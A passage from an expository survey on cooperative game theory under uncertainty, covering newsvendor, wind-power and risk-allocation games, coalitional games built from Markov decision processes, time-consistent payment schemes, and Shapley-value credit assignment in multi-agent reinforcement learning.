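To prove this, suppose the grand coalition follows the mixture. The balancing weights of the coalitions that contain a given player add up to 1, so by concavity that player's revenue is at least the weighted average of what the player would receive in those coalitions. The grand coalition's cost is at most the weighted sum of the coalitions' costs. Both bounds hold in every outcome and therefore on average, however the players' luck is correlated. If guards cannot be divided, the first step fails, because the mixture would put half of each guard at each of several doors.

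Many applications fit a still simpler pattern. Suppose each player i brings a random quantity Xᵢ, such as customers' demand or wind power, and a coalition's worth depends only on the total X_S of what its members bring, so that v(S) = f(X_S). Suppose also that scaling the quantity scales the worth, f(λX) = λf(X), and that pooling never hurts, f(X + Y) ≥ f(X) + f(Y). Then for any balancing weights,

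Σ λ(S) f(X_S) = Σ f(λ(S) X_S) ≤ f(Σ λ(S) X_S) = f(X_N).

The last step holds because each player's quantity has a total weight of 1. The game is therefore balanced.

Stock-ordering games have an explicit core division, which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Population Monotonicity in Newsvendor Games*, trace to work by Chen and Zhang in 2009. In profit terms, with a price of 1 and a unit cost of c, each shop earns a credit for every unit its customers wanted. The credit is 1 per unit if the pool has stock left over and 0 if the pool runs short. If stock and demand match exactly, it is a number between 0 and 1, chosen so that the average credit per unit over all outcomes is 1 − c.

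To see that these credits are in the core, let y be the credit per unit of demand in a given outcome. A coalition with demand D and an order of q sells the smaller of the two, which is at most (1 − y)q + yD. Since the average of 1 − y is c, the cost per unit ordered, the coalition's expected profit is at most the average of yD, which is what its members receive in credits. For the grand coalition with its best order, expected profit equals total credits.

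In the three-shop example, the pool orders one unit, which falls short of demand in state A and exactly meets it in state B. The credit is 0 in state A and 1 in state B, so shop 3 collects everything. The pool makes a profit of 1/2 in each state, but it credits nobody in state A and credits shop 3 with 1 in state B. Because the credits match the profit only on average, the shops need a reserve or some other way to pay the same expected amounts.

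### Topkis's condition for convexity

Pooling protects the core because it requires only that quantities combine without loss. Convexity asks for more. In terms of f, it requires

f(X + Y + Z) − f(X + Y) ≥ f(X + Z) − f(X),

so Z must add at least as much to a pool that already contains Y. When the benefit of pooling comes from evening out luck, Y may already have done the work that Z would do, as one left glove does for another.

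The mathematician Donald Topkis found conditions under which optimising coalitions do form a convex game. He developed the general theory in the 1970s and applied it to cooperative games in 1987. Describe a plan by a list of numbers, such as the amounts that a coalition invests in different activities. Given two plans x and y, let x∨y be the plan that takes the larger number in each position, and x∧y the plan that takes the smaller. There are two conditions. First, if x is available to S and y to T, then x∨y must be available to S∪T and x∧y to S∩T. Second, the payoffs must satisfy

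u(S∪T, x∨y) + u(S∩T, x∧y) ≥ u(S, x) + u(T, y).

To prove this, let x be the best plan for S and y the best plan for T. The right side is then v(S) + v(T), and the left side is at most v(S∪T) + v(S∩T), since those coalitions may have better plans.

The second condition requires activities to complement each other and players to complement the activities, so that doing more of one activity, or adding a member, never makes another activity less worthwhile. If the inequality holds in every outcome, it also holds for expected payoffs, so the game remains convex when coalitions must act before the outcome is known.

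For example, three firms must decide whether to adopt a common technical standard, at a cost of 2 each, before they know whether there will be a market for it. With probability 1/2 there is, and each pair of adopters earns 6, so three adopters earn 18 in total. Otherwise nobody earns anything. A single firm would earn nothing, and two firms would expect 3 and pay 4, so neither coalition should adopt. All three expect 9 and pay 6, so the grand coalition is worth 3 and every smaller one 0. This is a unanimity game with a prize of 3, so it is convex. If the firms could wait to see whether the market appears, a pair would expect 1 after costs and all three would expect 6, and that game is also convex. Having to act first reduces the firms' expected total from 6 to 3, but the Shapley value is in the core in both cases.

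The shops and the guards fail the second condition. Suppose shops 1 and 3 order one unit, and shops 2 and 3 do the same. Each pair expects 1/2. The combined plans also order one unit each, earning 1/2 for the three shops together and 0 for shop 3 alone, so the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1. In state A, shops 1 and 2 have two customers but only one unit. If guards 1 and 2 cover one door and guards 1 and 3 could also cover it, combining the plans puts guards 2 and 3 at the same door, where one of them is useless. The shops could have ordered a second unit if they had known the state, and the third guard could have worked elsewhere if the guards had known the door.

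Topkis's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for convexity. Stock-ordering games never satisfy them unless demands are trivial, because shops always compete for a fixed stock, but some of these games are still convex.

### Newsvendor games

Stock ordering is the oldest and most studied of these problems. Operations researchers call it the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to buy. In a newsvendor game, several sellers of the same item pool their demand and place one order.

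These games are always balanced. *Cores of Inventory Centralization Games* (Hartman, Dror and Shaked) first proved this for symmetric demand distributions and for jointly normal demands. *The newsvendor game has a non-empty core* (Scarsini, Müller and Shaked, 2002) then proved it for every joint distribution of demands. The earlier argument about scaling and pooling gives the same result when average demand is finite, because halving both demand and the order halves the profit, and two groups that merge their orders sell at least as much as they did apart.

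Convexity depends on the distribution of demand. Özen, Norde and Slikker studied independent demands with symmetric, single-peaked distributions in *On the convexity of newsvendor games* (2011). According to Chen and colleagues, Özen and colleagues proved convexity when the best order is the median of demand, and for three sellers whose demands have the same uniform distribution. They conjectured that three sellers with independent uniform demands always form a convex game, even if the ranges differ.

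Chen and colleagues proved that a newsvendor game with any number of players is convex if the demands are independent and continuous and the logarithm of each density is concave. Normal, exponential and uniform densities all have this property. The Shapley value of such a game is in the core, and no seller's expected cost rises when another seller joins.

With normal demands, a pool's expected cost is proportional to the standard deviation of its total demand. The larger the pool, the less an independent newcomer adds to that standard deviation, as with the pooled normal incomes judged by a quantile.

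The Shapley value can fall outside the core when demand is not continuous, even if the distributions satisfy the discrete version of the concavity condition. In an example from Chen and colleagues, each unit left over costs 0.4 and each unit short costs 0.6. Retailer 1 has a customer with probability 0.7, and retailers 2 and 3 each have one with probability 0.3, all independently. The expected cost is 0.327 for all three and 0.25 for retailers 2 and 3 alone. The Shapley value charges retailers 2 and 3 about 0.1257 each, a total of 0.2514. They would save only about half a percent of their cost by leaving, so in practice a small exit fee would keep them in the pool.

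The credit rule that always gives a core division also has this growth property when demands are independent and satisfy the concavity condition, whether they are discrete or continuous. Without that condition, the property can fail. In another example, the second retailer's demand is either 0 or 2 but never 1, which violates the condition. The first retailer pays 0.05 in a pool with the second, but 0.0625 once a third joins. Both divisions are in the core, but the first retailer would vote against admitting the third.

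Dependent demands usually break convexity. In *Large Newsvendor Games*, Montrucchio and Scarsini found an exception for jointly normal demands with equal variances and equal pairwise correlations. Small departures from this symmetry are enough to lose convexity. Chen and colleagues take three normal demands with equal variances and correlations of 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. Retailer 1 adds 3.42 to the standard deviation of retailer 3's demand, but 3.48 to that of retailers 2 and 3 together. In the normalised notation for three players, b + c is about 1.004, just above the limit of 1 for convexity. But 4c + a + b is about 2.97, well below the limit of 4, so the Shapley value is in the core.

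All of these results assume that sellers care only about expected profit or cost. Ryzák and Černý studied risk-averse players with normally distributed payoffs, and required an agreement to satisfy the players however risk-averse they are. They proved that such a stable agreement exists exactly when the expected game has a nonempty core and the players can divide the grand coalition's standard deviation so that no coalition bears more than it would on its own.

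### Pooled wind power

A wind farm sells a fixed amount of power a day ahead and pays a penalty if the wind falls short. Farms with different winds can offer one joint contract, so that strong wind at one makes up for weak wind at another. In *Wind Energy Aggregation*, Baeyens, Bitar and colleagues proved that the resulting game is balanced, again because expected profit scales with output and pooling never lowers the total. They also showed by example that the game need not be convex.

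Their example has three wind farms, each producing 1 or 2 units with equal probability. Farm 1's wind is independent of the others', and farms 2 and 3 always have the same wind. Power sells for 0.5 a unit, each unit short of the contract costs 1 on average, and extra output has no penalty. The best contract is the median of the pool's output, and the expected profit is half the average output in the worse half of outcomes. A single farm produces 1 unit in its worse half, so it is worth 0.5. Farm 1 and either of the others produce 2.5 units on average in their worse half, so together they are worth 1.25. Farms 2 and 3 gain nothing by pooling and are worth 1, and all three together are worth 1.75.

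Pooling therefore gains 0.25 for any coalition that contains farm 1 and at least one other farm, and nothing for other coalitions. This is the glove market again, with farm 1 as the scarce glove because its wind is different. The Shapley value is about (0.667, 0.542, 0.542), which is outside the core because it gives farms 1 and 2 about 1.208 when they could earn 1.25 together. The core contains only (0.75, 0.5, 0.5), so farm 1 takes the whole gain. Farms in the same valley can expect this split if a single distant farm offers to join them, because they are substitutes for each other.

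Baeyens and colleagues suggest finding a stable division by solving one linear program that minimises the largest complaint of any coalition. Since the game is balanced, the minimum is never above zero, and in the example this method gives the core division.

That division fixes what each farm should receive on average, but the pool earns a different amount every day. One simple rule is to split each day's profit in the same proportions. If daily profits are independent and identically distributed, each farm's average payment approaches its core share. A farm may still leave after a long run of days on which it would have earned more alone.

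The core is still nonempty in some more realistic models of power markets. *Optimal sharing of quantity risk for a coalition of wind power producers* (2012) proves this for farms at different points of the grid, where prices differ, when the farms can adjust after seeing the wind. *Wind aggregation via risky power markets* proposes a market in which farms trade claims on their uncertain output. In equilibrium, the farms' profits add up to what the grand coalition would earn and are always in the core, without any central agreement.

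Stability on average may not be enough for a joint investment, because the partners cannot average the outcomes over many days. In *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025) consider a network operator and several service providers who pay together for computers close to the users before they know how much demand there will be. The grand coalition is stable in the expected game but may not be once the revenues are known, so the paper gives a lower bound on the probability that it still is. In the simulations, the bound reaches 1 when the providers are of similar size. When revenues vary strongly, the bound can be too low to be informative, even though the investment is still very likely to be profitable for everyone.

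### Sharing out risk

A regulator requires a bank with several divisions to hold cash against losses. Losses in one division's portfolio may coincide with gains in another's, so the bank needs less cash than its divisions would need separately. The problem is how to divide the saving among them. *Stable Allocations of Risk* (Csóka, Herings and Kóczy, 2007) defines the worth of a coalition of divisions as minus the cash requirement of its combined portfolio.

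In these games, the cash requirement is assumed to be a coherent measure of risk. A portfolio that pays more in every state never needs more cash, and combining portfolios never raises the total requirement. Multiplying a portfolio by a positive factor multiplies the requirement by the same factor, and adding a sure payment lowers it by the present value of that payment. The scaling-and-pooling argument needs only the properties for combining and multiplying portfolios, so these games are totally balanced.

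Conversely, every totally balanced game is a risk allocation game. To prove this, Csóka and colleagues create one state of the world for each coalition. In the state for coalition C, the members of C receive a core division of their own game, and everyone else receives a large payoff. The measure of risk depends only on the worst state, which for each coalition is its own. Csóka and Herings later found, in *Risk allocation under liquidity constraints*, that the class of games stays the same when portfolios must hold enough easily sold assets.

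Two states are enough to produce the glove market. Suppose portfolios 1 and 2 each pay 1 in state A and nothing in state B, while portfolio 3 pays nothing in state A and 1 in state B. If a coalition's value is its total payment in its worst state, that value equals its number of matched pairs. The stock-ordering example has the same structure, with customers in place of payments.

Michel Denault showed in 2001 that convexity is out of reach for a risk measure that has to work for all portfolios, unless the measure is additive, in which case there is no saving from diversification to share. The argument takes three portfolios. Write f for minus the cash requirement, let portfolio 3 be any W, portfolio 2 any Z, and portfolio 1 the exact opposite of W. Portfolios 1 and 3 cancel, so together they are worth 0, and all three together are worth f(Z). If the game is convex, then

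f(Z) + f(W) ≥ 0 + f(Z + W).

Since pooling never hurts, the reverse inequality also holds, so f(Z + W) = f(Z) + f(W) for every Z and W.

Convexity returns in one important case, when the portfolios are risky but their total is not. Take two coalitions S and T that together include everyone, and suppose interest rates are zero. Adding their portfolios counts the members of S∩T twice and everyone else once, so the sum is the riskless total plus the portfolio of S∩T. A sure payment adds its full amount to the worth, and therefore

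v(S) + v(T) ≤ f(X_N + X_{S∩T}) = v(N) + v(S∩T).

With three players, if two coalitions overlap, either one contains the other or together they include everyone, so this proves that the game is convex. The same reasoning applies to three shops that compete for a market of fixed size. The Shapley value of their joint order is in the core no matter how randomly the customers divide between the shops.

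With four or more players, two overlapping coalitions can still leave somebody out, so the portfolio of their union may be risky even when the total is riskless. Csóka and colleagues proved that the games that can arise from a riskless total are precisely the exact games. In an exact game, each coalition has some core division that gives it no more than its own worth. Rabie's five-player game is exact, so some group of players can have a reason to reject the Shapley value even when the five portfolios add up to a sure total.

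## Coalitional games built from Markov decision processes

The shops and the guards acted once and then learned the outcome, but many teams act repeatedly, and what they do at one step changes what they can do at the next. A Markov decision process is the standard model for this. At each step the environment is in one of several states. The agents choose actions and receive a reward, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that may depend on those actions. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the agents have their own rewards and may work against one another, the model becomes a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953, the same year as the Shapley value.

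Take a coalition S and suppose for now that nobody else is around. Its worth in state s is the largest expected discounted reward that it can earn from there on:

v(S, s) = maxₐ [ r(S, s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(S, s′) ].

Here a is a joint action of the members, r is the reward it brings, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Every state has its own induced game, so a team can start in a state whose game is convex and later reach one whose game is not.

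### What the outsiders do

The formula ignores everyone outside S, which suits agents who would take their work to a separate site. If all the agents share one environment, S's reward still depends on what the outsiders do after S leaves the full coalition. Parilina's *A Survey on Cooperative Stochastic Games with Finite and Infinite Duration* lists six ways to define a coalition's worth in that case, and they can lead to quite different games.

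The simplest stochastic game has a single state that repeats forever. Suppose three firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 24 minus the total quantity sold. If outsiders are absent, any coalition has a monopoly, sells 12 units at a price of 12 and earns 144 per step. If outsiders are hostile, they sell 24 units, which drives the price to zero, and the coalition earns nothing. If everyone sells the quantity that is best given what the others sell, three separate firms sell 6 units each and earn 36 each, while a pair acting as one firm against the third sells 8 units and earns 64. If the third firm instead keeps selling 6 units, the pair does best to sell 9 units at a price of 9 and earns 81.

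| Outsiders | One firm | Two firms | Three firms | Induced game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 144 | 144 | 144 | Empty core |
| Hostile | 0 | 0 | 144 | Convex |
| Respond in equilibrium | 36 | 64 | 144 | Not superadditive, nonempty core |
| Keep their old quantities | 36 | 81 | 144 | Convex |

These are earnings per step. Over an infinite horizon, each is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which does not change the last column.

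The hostile version goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. A coalition's worth is the most that it can secure whatever the others do, which is the value of a zero-sum game between the coalition and everyone else. Shapley's 1953 theorem guarantees that this value exists in a discounted stochastic game. The induced game is always superadditive, because two coalitions that merge can each keep using the strategy that secured its own worth. A coalition that responds as well as it can to any behaviour of the outsiders earns at least its hostile worth, so every core division in the equilibrium version is also a core division in the hostile version, but the converse need not hold.

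The hostile version is weak because outsiders may be able to hurt S only by ruining themselves, as Shapley pointed out in 1967. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, calls it overly pessimistic outside zero-sum games and prefers equilibrium payoffs. But a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the coalition has no definite worth. The payoff may also depend on whether the outsiders have formed a coalition with each other. Merging can even lower the members' total payoff, as in the table, where two separate firms earn 72 between them and a merged pair earns 64.

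Equilibrium play doesn't guarantee convexity either. Chan proved that every superadditive game, convex or not, is the equilibrium version of some strategic game, so any convexity has to come from the particular rewards and transitions.

### Transitions that nobody controls

In one important case the long-run game inherits convexity from its parts. Write w(S, s) for the most that S can earn in state s in a single step. These worths form the stage game of state s. If no action affects the transitions, a coalition never has a reason to give up reward now in order to reach a better state later, so it does what is best at each step, and

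v(S, s) = Σ m(s, s′) w(S, s′).

The weight m(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of steps the environment spends in s′ when it starts in s. These weights are the same for every coalition, so the long-run game is a weighted sum of the stage games. It is convex if every stage game is convex, for the same reason as the expected game.

Suppose, for example, that the warehouse is equally likely to be busy or quiet at the next step, whatever the team does. When it is busy, the worths are those of the warehouse game. When it is quiet, the players earn 5, 5 and 2 and gain nothing by cooperating. With γ = 0.9 and a busy start, the expected discounted number of steps is 5.5 for busy and 4.5 for quiet, so the long-run game is 5.5 times the busy game plus 4.5 times the quiet one. Both games are convex, so this weighted sum is too. Player 1's Shapley value is 5.5 × 14⅔ + 4.5 × 5, or about 103.2,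 and the team can provide this by paying player 1 14⅔ in every busy step and 5 in every quiet one.

*Cooperative Markov Decision Processes*, by Avrachenkov, Cottatellucci and Maggi, proves a companion result for the core. If the players' actions do not affect the transitions and every stage game has a nonempty core, the team can divide the reward at each step using an allocation in the core of the current stage game, and the expected totals are in the core of the long-run game from every state. *Confidence intervals for Shapley value in Markovian dynamic games* (2012), by the same three authors, includes an application to transmitters that share a radio channel whose quality varies randomly. There a coalition's capacity is an upper limit on its members' transmission rates, so the inequalities that define convexity and the core are reversed, and the Shapley value again lies in the core.

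### A project that agents can retry

When actions affect the transitions, different coalitions spend different amounts of time in each state, so the state weights are no longer the same for every coalition. For example, a project might pay 1 on the step after the agents finish it. One agent alone never finishes it, two together finish with probability p per step and can keep trying, and three together always finish in one step. The discount factor is 0.9, and agents outside the coalition are absent.

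All three agents together are worth 0.9, and one agent is worth 0. The worth W of a pair satisfies

W = 0.9 [ p + (1 − p) W ], so W = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

At p = 0 the game is a unanimity game and therefore convex. For two overlapping pairs, convexity requires 0.9 + 0 ≥ 2W, which holds up to p = 1/11. The Bondareva–Shapley condition for three players is 3W ≤ 2 × 0.9, which holds up to p = 1/6. For p between 1/11 and 1/6, the game is not convex, but the Shapley value, which gives each player 0.3, is still in the core. Above 1/6 the core is empty.

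For a general discount factor, divide the pair's worth by the team's worth of γ:

q = p / (1 − γ + γp).

This ratio has a simple meaning. Instead of discounting, imagine that after each failed attempt the client cancels the project with probability 1 − γ. Then q is the probability that the pair finishes before the client cancels. The induced game is a scaled copy of the earlier game in which any two agents can complete a task with a given probability, now with q as that probability. That game was convex up to 1/2 and had a nonempty core up to 2/3. Solving q = 1/2 and q = 2/3 for p gives

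convex up to p = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), core nonempty up to p = 2(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

| Discount factor | Convex up to p = | Core nonempty up to p = |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| 0.99 | 1/101 | 1/51 |

Both limits go to zero as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, a pair that succeeds only once in fifty attempts can empty the core. Small probabilities matter because a failure only delays the pair's success.

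It also matters that there is only one project. If the client offered a new one at every step, regardless of what happened to the last, no action would affect the transitions. A pair would then be worth 9p and the whole team 9, and the game would be convex up to p = 1/2. With a single project, the whole team finishes at once and has nothing left to do, while a pair that fails can try again. At p = 0.1, the expected discounted number of steps with the project open is 1 for the team and about 5.3 for a pair. Unlike the guards at the two doors, everyone here knows all the probabilities, so the game loses its convexity only because of the transitions.

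If one agent is indispensable, the Shapley value can lie outside the core even when the core is nonempty. Suppose agents 1 and 3 can finish with probability p, as can agents 2 and 3, but agents 1 and 2 never can. The core is then nonempty for every p, because no coalition can gain by leaving if agent 3 receives everything. With γ = 0.9, the game is convex only up to p = 1/11. In the three-player condition 4c + a + b ≤ 4, a is 0 and b and c are both q, so the Shapley value is in the core as long as q ≤ 0.8, which means p ≤ 2/7 for the same γ. If the agents had a single attempt, the limit would be p = 0.8. At p = 1 the game is the glove market.

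### A game that changes on the way

A division can be in the core when the team signs the contract but outside it a few steps later. For example, suppose the project is preceded by a design step that needs all three agents. Once the design exists, the rest of the project is unchanged, and agents who leave can take a copy of the design with them.

At the start, one or two agents cannot earn anything, and all three together are worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is a unanimity game, so it is convex and its core contains every way of splitting 0.81. Suppose p is 0.1 and the agents agree to give everything to agent 1. When the design is ready, agents 2 and 3 can leave and expect 0.47 between them, while the agreement gives them nothing. An equal split would have kept the three together, since it gives each pair 0.6 at that point.

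With p = 1/4, no agreement holds. After the design step, a pair can expect 0.69 and the whole team has 0.9 to share. Three times 0.69 is more than twice 0.9, so the core is now empty, although the game is convex at the start. The agents could still protect the project with deposits, which someone would have to hold. If each agent would lose a deposit worth 0.05 at that point by leaving, an equal split keeps every pair in the team.

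### Paying as the game unfolds

Leon Petrosyan raised this problem in the 1970s for games in continuous time, and with his colleagues in St Petersburg later carried his solution over to stochastic games. The players choose a division for every state, not only for the first one. Let x(s) be the division for state s. It might be the Shapley value of the induced game there, or a point in its core. In state s the players then receive

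b(s) = x(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s) x(s′),

where the probabilities are those of the grand coalition's best plan. Each player gets the difference between its entitlement now and the discounted value of what it expects to be entitled to at the next step. From any state on, the expected discounted payments add up to x(s), so the players would gain nothing by stopping to work out the division afresh. Petrosyan called this property time consistency.

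Avrachenkov and colleagues proved that this is the only scheme that delivers x(s) from every state with payments that depend only on the current state. They also showed that the payments in each state add up to the reward the team earns there, so the team never needs to save or borrow to make them. If x(s) is in the core for every state s, no coalition can gain by leaving in any state.

Parilina gives an example of two firms in a market where demand is low or high. In low demand, the firms collude and earn 7 each, and demand then rises with probability 0.7. In high demand, they could collude and earn 9 each, but demand would then fall with probability 0.9. If firm 1 undercuts firm 2 instead, firm 1 earns 16.5, firm 2 earns 1, and demand stays high with probability 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99 and both starting states equally likely, the best joint plan is to collude in low demand and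 have firm 1 undercut firm 2 in high demand. This plan is worth about 1,704.6. Without transfers, firm 1 would get 1,526.8 and firm 2 only 177.8, although firm 2 can secure 500 by itself. The Shapley value is 872.1 for firm 1 and 832.5 for firm 2.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earned in low demand | 7 | 7 |
| Paid under the scheme | 6.50 | 7.50 |
| Earned in high demand | 16.5 | 1 |
| Paid under the scheme | 9.05 | 8.45 |

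So firm 1 hands over half a unit in each step of low demand and about 7.4 units in each step of high demand. The firms don't need a court to enforce this. If firm 1 cheats in low demand and firm 2 stops cooperating from then on, firm 1 can expect about 542 instead of 871, and firm 2 about 503 instead of 832.

The payments can be negative. In a smaller example of Parilina's, without discounting, player 1's Shapley value is 5.25 in one state and either 6 or 5, with equal probability, in the next. The scheme's payment to player 1 in the first state is 5.25 − 5.5 = −0.25, so the player must pay in. To avoid this, Parilina splits each state's reward in proportion to the Shapley values there. Player 1 then receives about 0.78 out of the reward of 2 and expects 6.28 in total from that state on. This division is time consistent, but it is the Shapley value of a modified game, not the original one.

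### Staying for one more step

Time consistency compares leaving now with staying forever. A coalition can also stay for one more step, collect its payments and leave then. It does at least as well by waiting if, in state s, the payments to its members satisfy

b(S, s) ≥ v(S, s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s) v(S, s′).

Avrachenkov and colleagues call this cooperation maintenance, after a 2010 study of a fish war by Mazalov and Rettieva. They proved that if the condition holds in every state, a coalition also does at least as well by leaving after any number of steps as by leaving now, and the expected totals are in the core of every state's game. Payments that meet the condition are harder to find than core divisions, and none exist in the design example with p = 1/4.

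The right side of the inequality is a game, which one might call the one-step game of state s, and the condition requires the payments to be in its core. Because the Shapley value is additive, the scheme that delivers the Shapley value of every long-run game pays the Shapley value of the one-step game in each state. If every one-step game is convex, these payments meet the condition. The long-run games are then convex too, since each is a sum of the one-step games, weighted by the grand coalition's expected visits to each state. When nobody controls the transitions, the one-step games are the stage games.

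When agents do control the transitions, Avrachenkov and colleagues show that the Shapley scheme satisfies cooperation maintenance if players are impatient enough, meaning that the discount factor γ is close enough to 0. They assume hostile outsiders and strictly convex stage games, in which the convexity inequality is strict unless one coalition contains the other. The payments in each state are also in the core of that state's stage game, so even a player who cares only about the current step has no reason to leave. These results follow by continuity. At γ = 0 the long-run game is the stage game, whose Shapley value is strictly inside the core, and a small change in γ changes the coalition values and payments only slightly.

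The theorem does not give a figure for "close enough", but in the project example, where outsiders are absent, we can find one by solving the earlier thresholds for γ. If a pair succeeds one time in four, the game is convex up to γ = 2/3 and its core is nonempty up to γ = 5/6. Discount factors of 0.9 or more, which are common in practice, exceed both thresholds.

Players who settle on the core instead of a single division may, at a later state, prefer a different core division from the one they first had in mind. Parilina shows that the same one-step condition lets them switch. A coalition's payment in the current state is at least its one-step worth, any core division chosen later gives it at least its worth from then on, and the two together are at least v(S, s).

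*On a Simplified Method of Defining Characteristic Function in Stochastic Games* (Parilina and Petrosyan, 2020) uses this idea to avoid solving a zero-sum stochastic game for every coalition, as the hostile version requires. It replaces the worth of each coalition smaller than N with the largest reward the coalition can secure in any single state, repeated at every step forever. This is at least as much as the coalition could get by leaving, so any division in the core of the simplified game is also in the core of the hostile version.

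In their example, three players move between two states with γ = 0.9. The grand coalition is worth 252.07 from state 1 and 245.86 from state 2. The players choose the core divisions (100, 100, 52.07) and (50, 95.86, 100). To deliver these, the scheme pays (32.50, 11.86, −16.36) in state 1 and (−40, 5.86, 53.14) in state 2. Player 3 pays in state 1 and receives money in state 2, while player 1 does the opposite.

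The paper's theorem would allow the players to switch to any other core division at the next step, but its proof covers only players who keep to the divisions they first chose. In this example, the core includes divisions that give player 3 only 10, which is what player 3 could get alone. Switching to one of these after state 1 would hurt player 3, whose total from state 1 would be −16.36 + 0.9 × 10 = −7.36. An equal split in both states avoids the problem. It gives each player 9⅓ in state 1 and 6⅓ in state 2, which meets the one-step condition in both.

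### Sequential and dynamic cores

Economists studying trade over several periods independently developed similar ideas. Lehrer and Scarsini (2018), in *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games*, trace them to Kranich, Perea and Peters, who distinguished several cores for a fixed sequence of games. In the classical core, coalitions consider leaving only at the start. In the strong sequential core, they may leave at any stage but must then stay out. In 2007, Predtetchinski extended the strong sequential core to games without an end, where a Markov chain outside the players' control determines the next game, and gave conditions under which this core is nonempty. Players in that model cannot transfer payoff to one another one for one. If they can, the result of Avrachenkov and colleagues for uncontrolled transitions implies that the strong sequential core is nonempty whenever every stage game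 has a nonempty core. In the design example with p = 1/4, where the agents do affect the transitions, the strong sequential core is empty.

In Lehrer and Scarsini's model, each game depends on how the players divided the proceeds of the previous one. Their motivating example is a group of firms that must spend part of their income on maintenance, so a firm that receives little now produces less later. Because a division affects the future worths of coalitions as well as present incentives, they define three cores.

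A sequence of payments is in the fair core if each coalition's payments are worth at least as much, in present value, as its worths along the path that the group actually follows. In one example, three players share 1 at every step, starting with the majority game. If no player takes more than 4/5, the next game is the majority game again. If one player takes everything, then at the next step each of the other two can earn 1/2 alone and the one who took everything can earn nothing. If the players take turns receiving the whole 1, each averages 1/3, which is also the average of what each could earn alone. For patient players, this rotation is in the fair core up to a small margin. The players cannot satisfy everyone at every step, because after one player has taken everything, the only core division gives the other two 1/2 each, which brings back the majority game, whose core is empty.

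The stable core instead compares a coalition's payments with what it could earn by leaving and operating alone from then on. A group can therefore be more stable than one would expect from its stage games. Lehrer and Scarsini describe a majority game that repeats at every step, where the income of a coalition that leaves falls to a quarter or less at each step. Every stage game has an empty core, so the fair core is empty too. The stable core is not empty, because a majority that left would soon have almost nothing to share.

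The credible core counts a threat to leave only if the departing coalition would itself stay together. The weak sequential core, which Kranich, Perea and Peters studied and whose definition Habis and Herings later corrected, rests on a similar idea. The credibility requirement does not help in the design example. Two agents who leave with the design can share the 0.69 equally, and neither can finish the project alone, so their threat is credible.

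## Shapley credit in multi-agent reinforcement learning

To compute the payments in the last section, the players must know every transition probability and every coalition's worth, but a team that learns by trial and error starts out knowing neither. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment and gradually change their behaviour to earn more reward. Often they see only the whole team's reward at each step, but each agent needs its own signal about whether its action helped. This is the credit assignment problem. Some researchers have tackled it with the Shapley value, and have cited Shapley's 1971 theorem as a guarantee that the resulting credits are in the core.

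### Sharing the reward or dividing it

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A Q-value is the expected discounted reward from taking given actions in a given state, and a learner improves its policy by shifting towards actions with higher Q-values. The simplest way to train a team is to give every agent the team's Q-value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Shapley Q-value* that this amounts to an equal split, because dividing every agent's objective by the number of agents does not change which policy maximises it. Under this rule no agent can gain at the team's expense. But if two cars cross a junction safely while a third causes a collision, all three receive the same penalty, and the two careful drivers learn little about their own driving.

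Other methods try to estimate what each agent contributed. COMA (2018) compares the team's Q-value with its average when one agent's action varies and the others' stay fixed. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, describe this difference as the marginal contribution of an agent that joins last, and note that such credits need not add up to the team's value. VDN learns a Q-value for each agent and makes them add up to the team's. QMIX allows the team's value to be any increasing function of the agents' values. With either VDN or QMIX, the agents can train together and act separately, because the action with the highest Q-value for each agent is also its part of the team's best joint action.

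### The Shapley Q-value

The SQDDPG algorithm of Wang, Zhang and colleagues credits each agent with the average, over all joining orders, of what it adds to the Q-value of the agents before it. Because learning a separate Q-value for every coalition would be slow and unstable, a neural network estimates the marginal contribution directly. Its input is the state and the actions of the agent and its predecessors, with zeros in place of everyone else's actions. The algorithm estimates each agent's credit by averaging the network's output over a few randomly drawn coalitions. Training adjusts the network so that the agents' credits in one step add up to the team's reward plus γ times the sum of their credits in the next.

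Wang and colleagues tested it on three small tasks:

- In Cooperative Navigation, three agents had to cover three targets. SQDDPG learned faster than four other algorithms, and faster still with more sampled coalitions, though a single sample led to almost the same final performance.
- In Prey-and-Predator, three predators chased a randomly moving prey. SQDDPG learned fastest and ended up needing about 25 steps for a capture.
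- In Traffic Junction, cars had to avoid collisions without communicating. SQDDPG succeeded in 87.0 percent of episodes on the hardest version, against 85.3 percent for COMA. On the easiest version, four of the five algorithms were within a percentage point of each other.

They also checked whether predators closer to the prey received more credit. The correlation between credit and the reciprocal of distance was 0.32 for SQDDPG, 0.13 for COMA and about 0.05 or less for the other algorithms.

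The training rule constrains only the sum of the credits. Suppose a glove market repeats forever in a single state and the team earns 1 per step, so with γ = 0.9 the team's value is 10. Equal credits of 3⅓ satisfy the rule, and so do the Shapley credits (1⅔, 1⅔, 6⅔) and the core division (0, 0, 10). All three agents acted on every step in the training data, so the data contain no information about what agents 1 and 3 would earn without agent 2. The correlation of 0.32 shows that the learned credits contained some information about the agents' roles, but not that they were Shapley values.

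### SHAQ and the Markov core

SHAQ, short for Shapley Q-learning, came with a fuller theory. Its model is the Markov convex game, a Markov decision process in which every coalition has its own rewards, and a coalition's worth is defined as in the last section for the case where outsiders are absent. (In the convex Markov games of Gemp and colleagues, "convex" instead describes the players' preferences over how often they visit each state and take each action.) The Markov core contains the payment schemes that are in the core of every state's game, and the Markov Shapley value is the Shapley value of each state's game. Wang and colleagues' main stability theorem is that the optimal Markov Shapley value is in the Markov core. They conclude that under SHAQ no agent has an incentive to leave the team.

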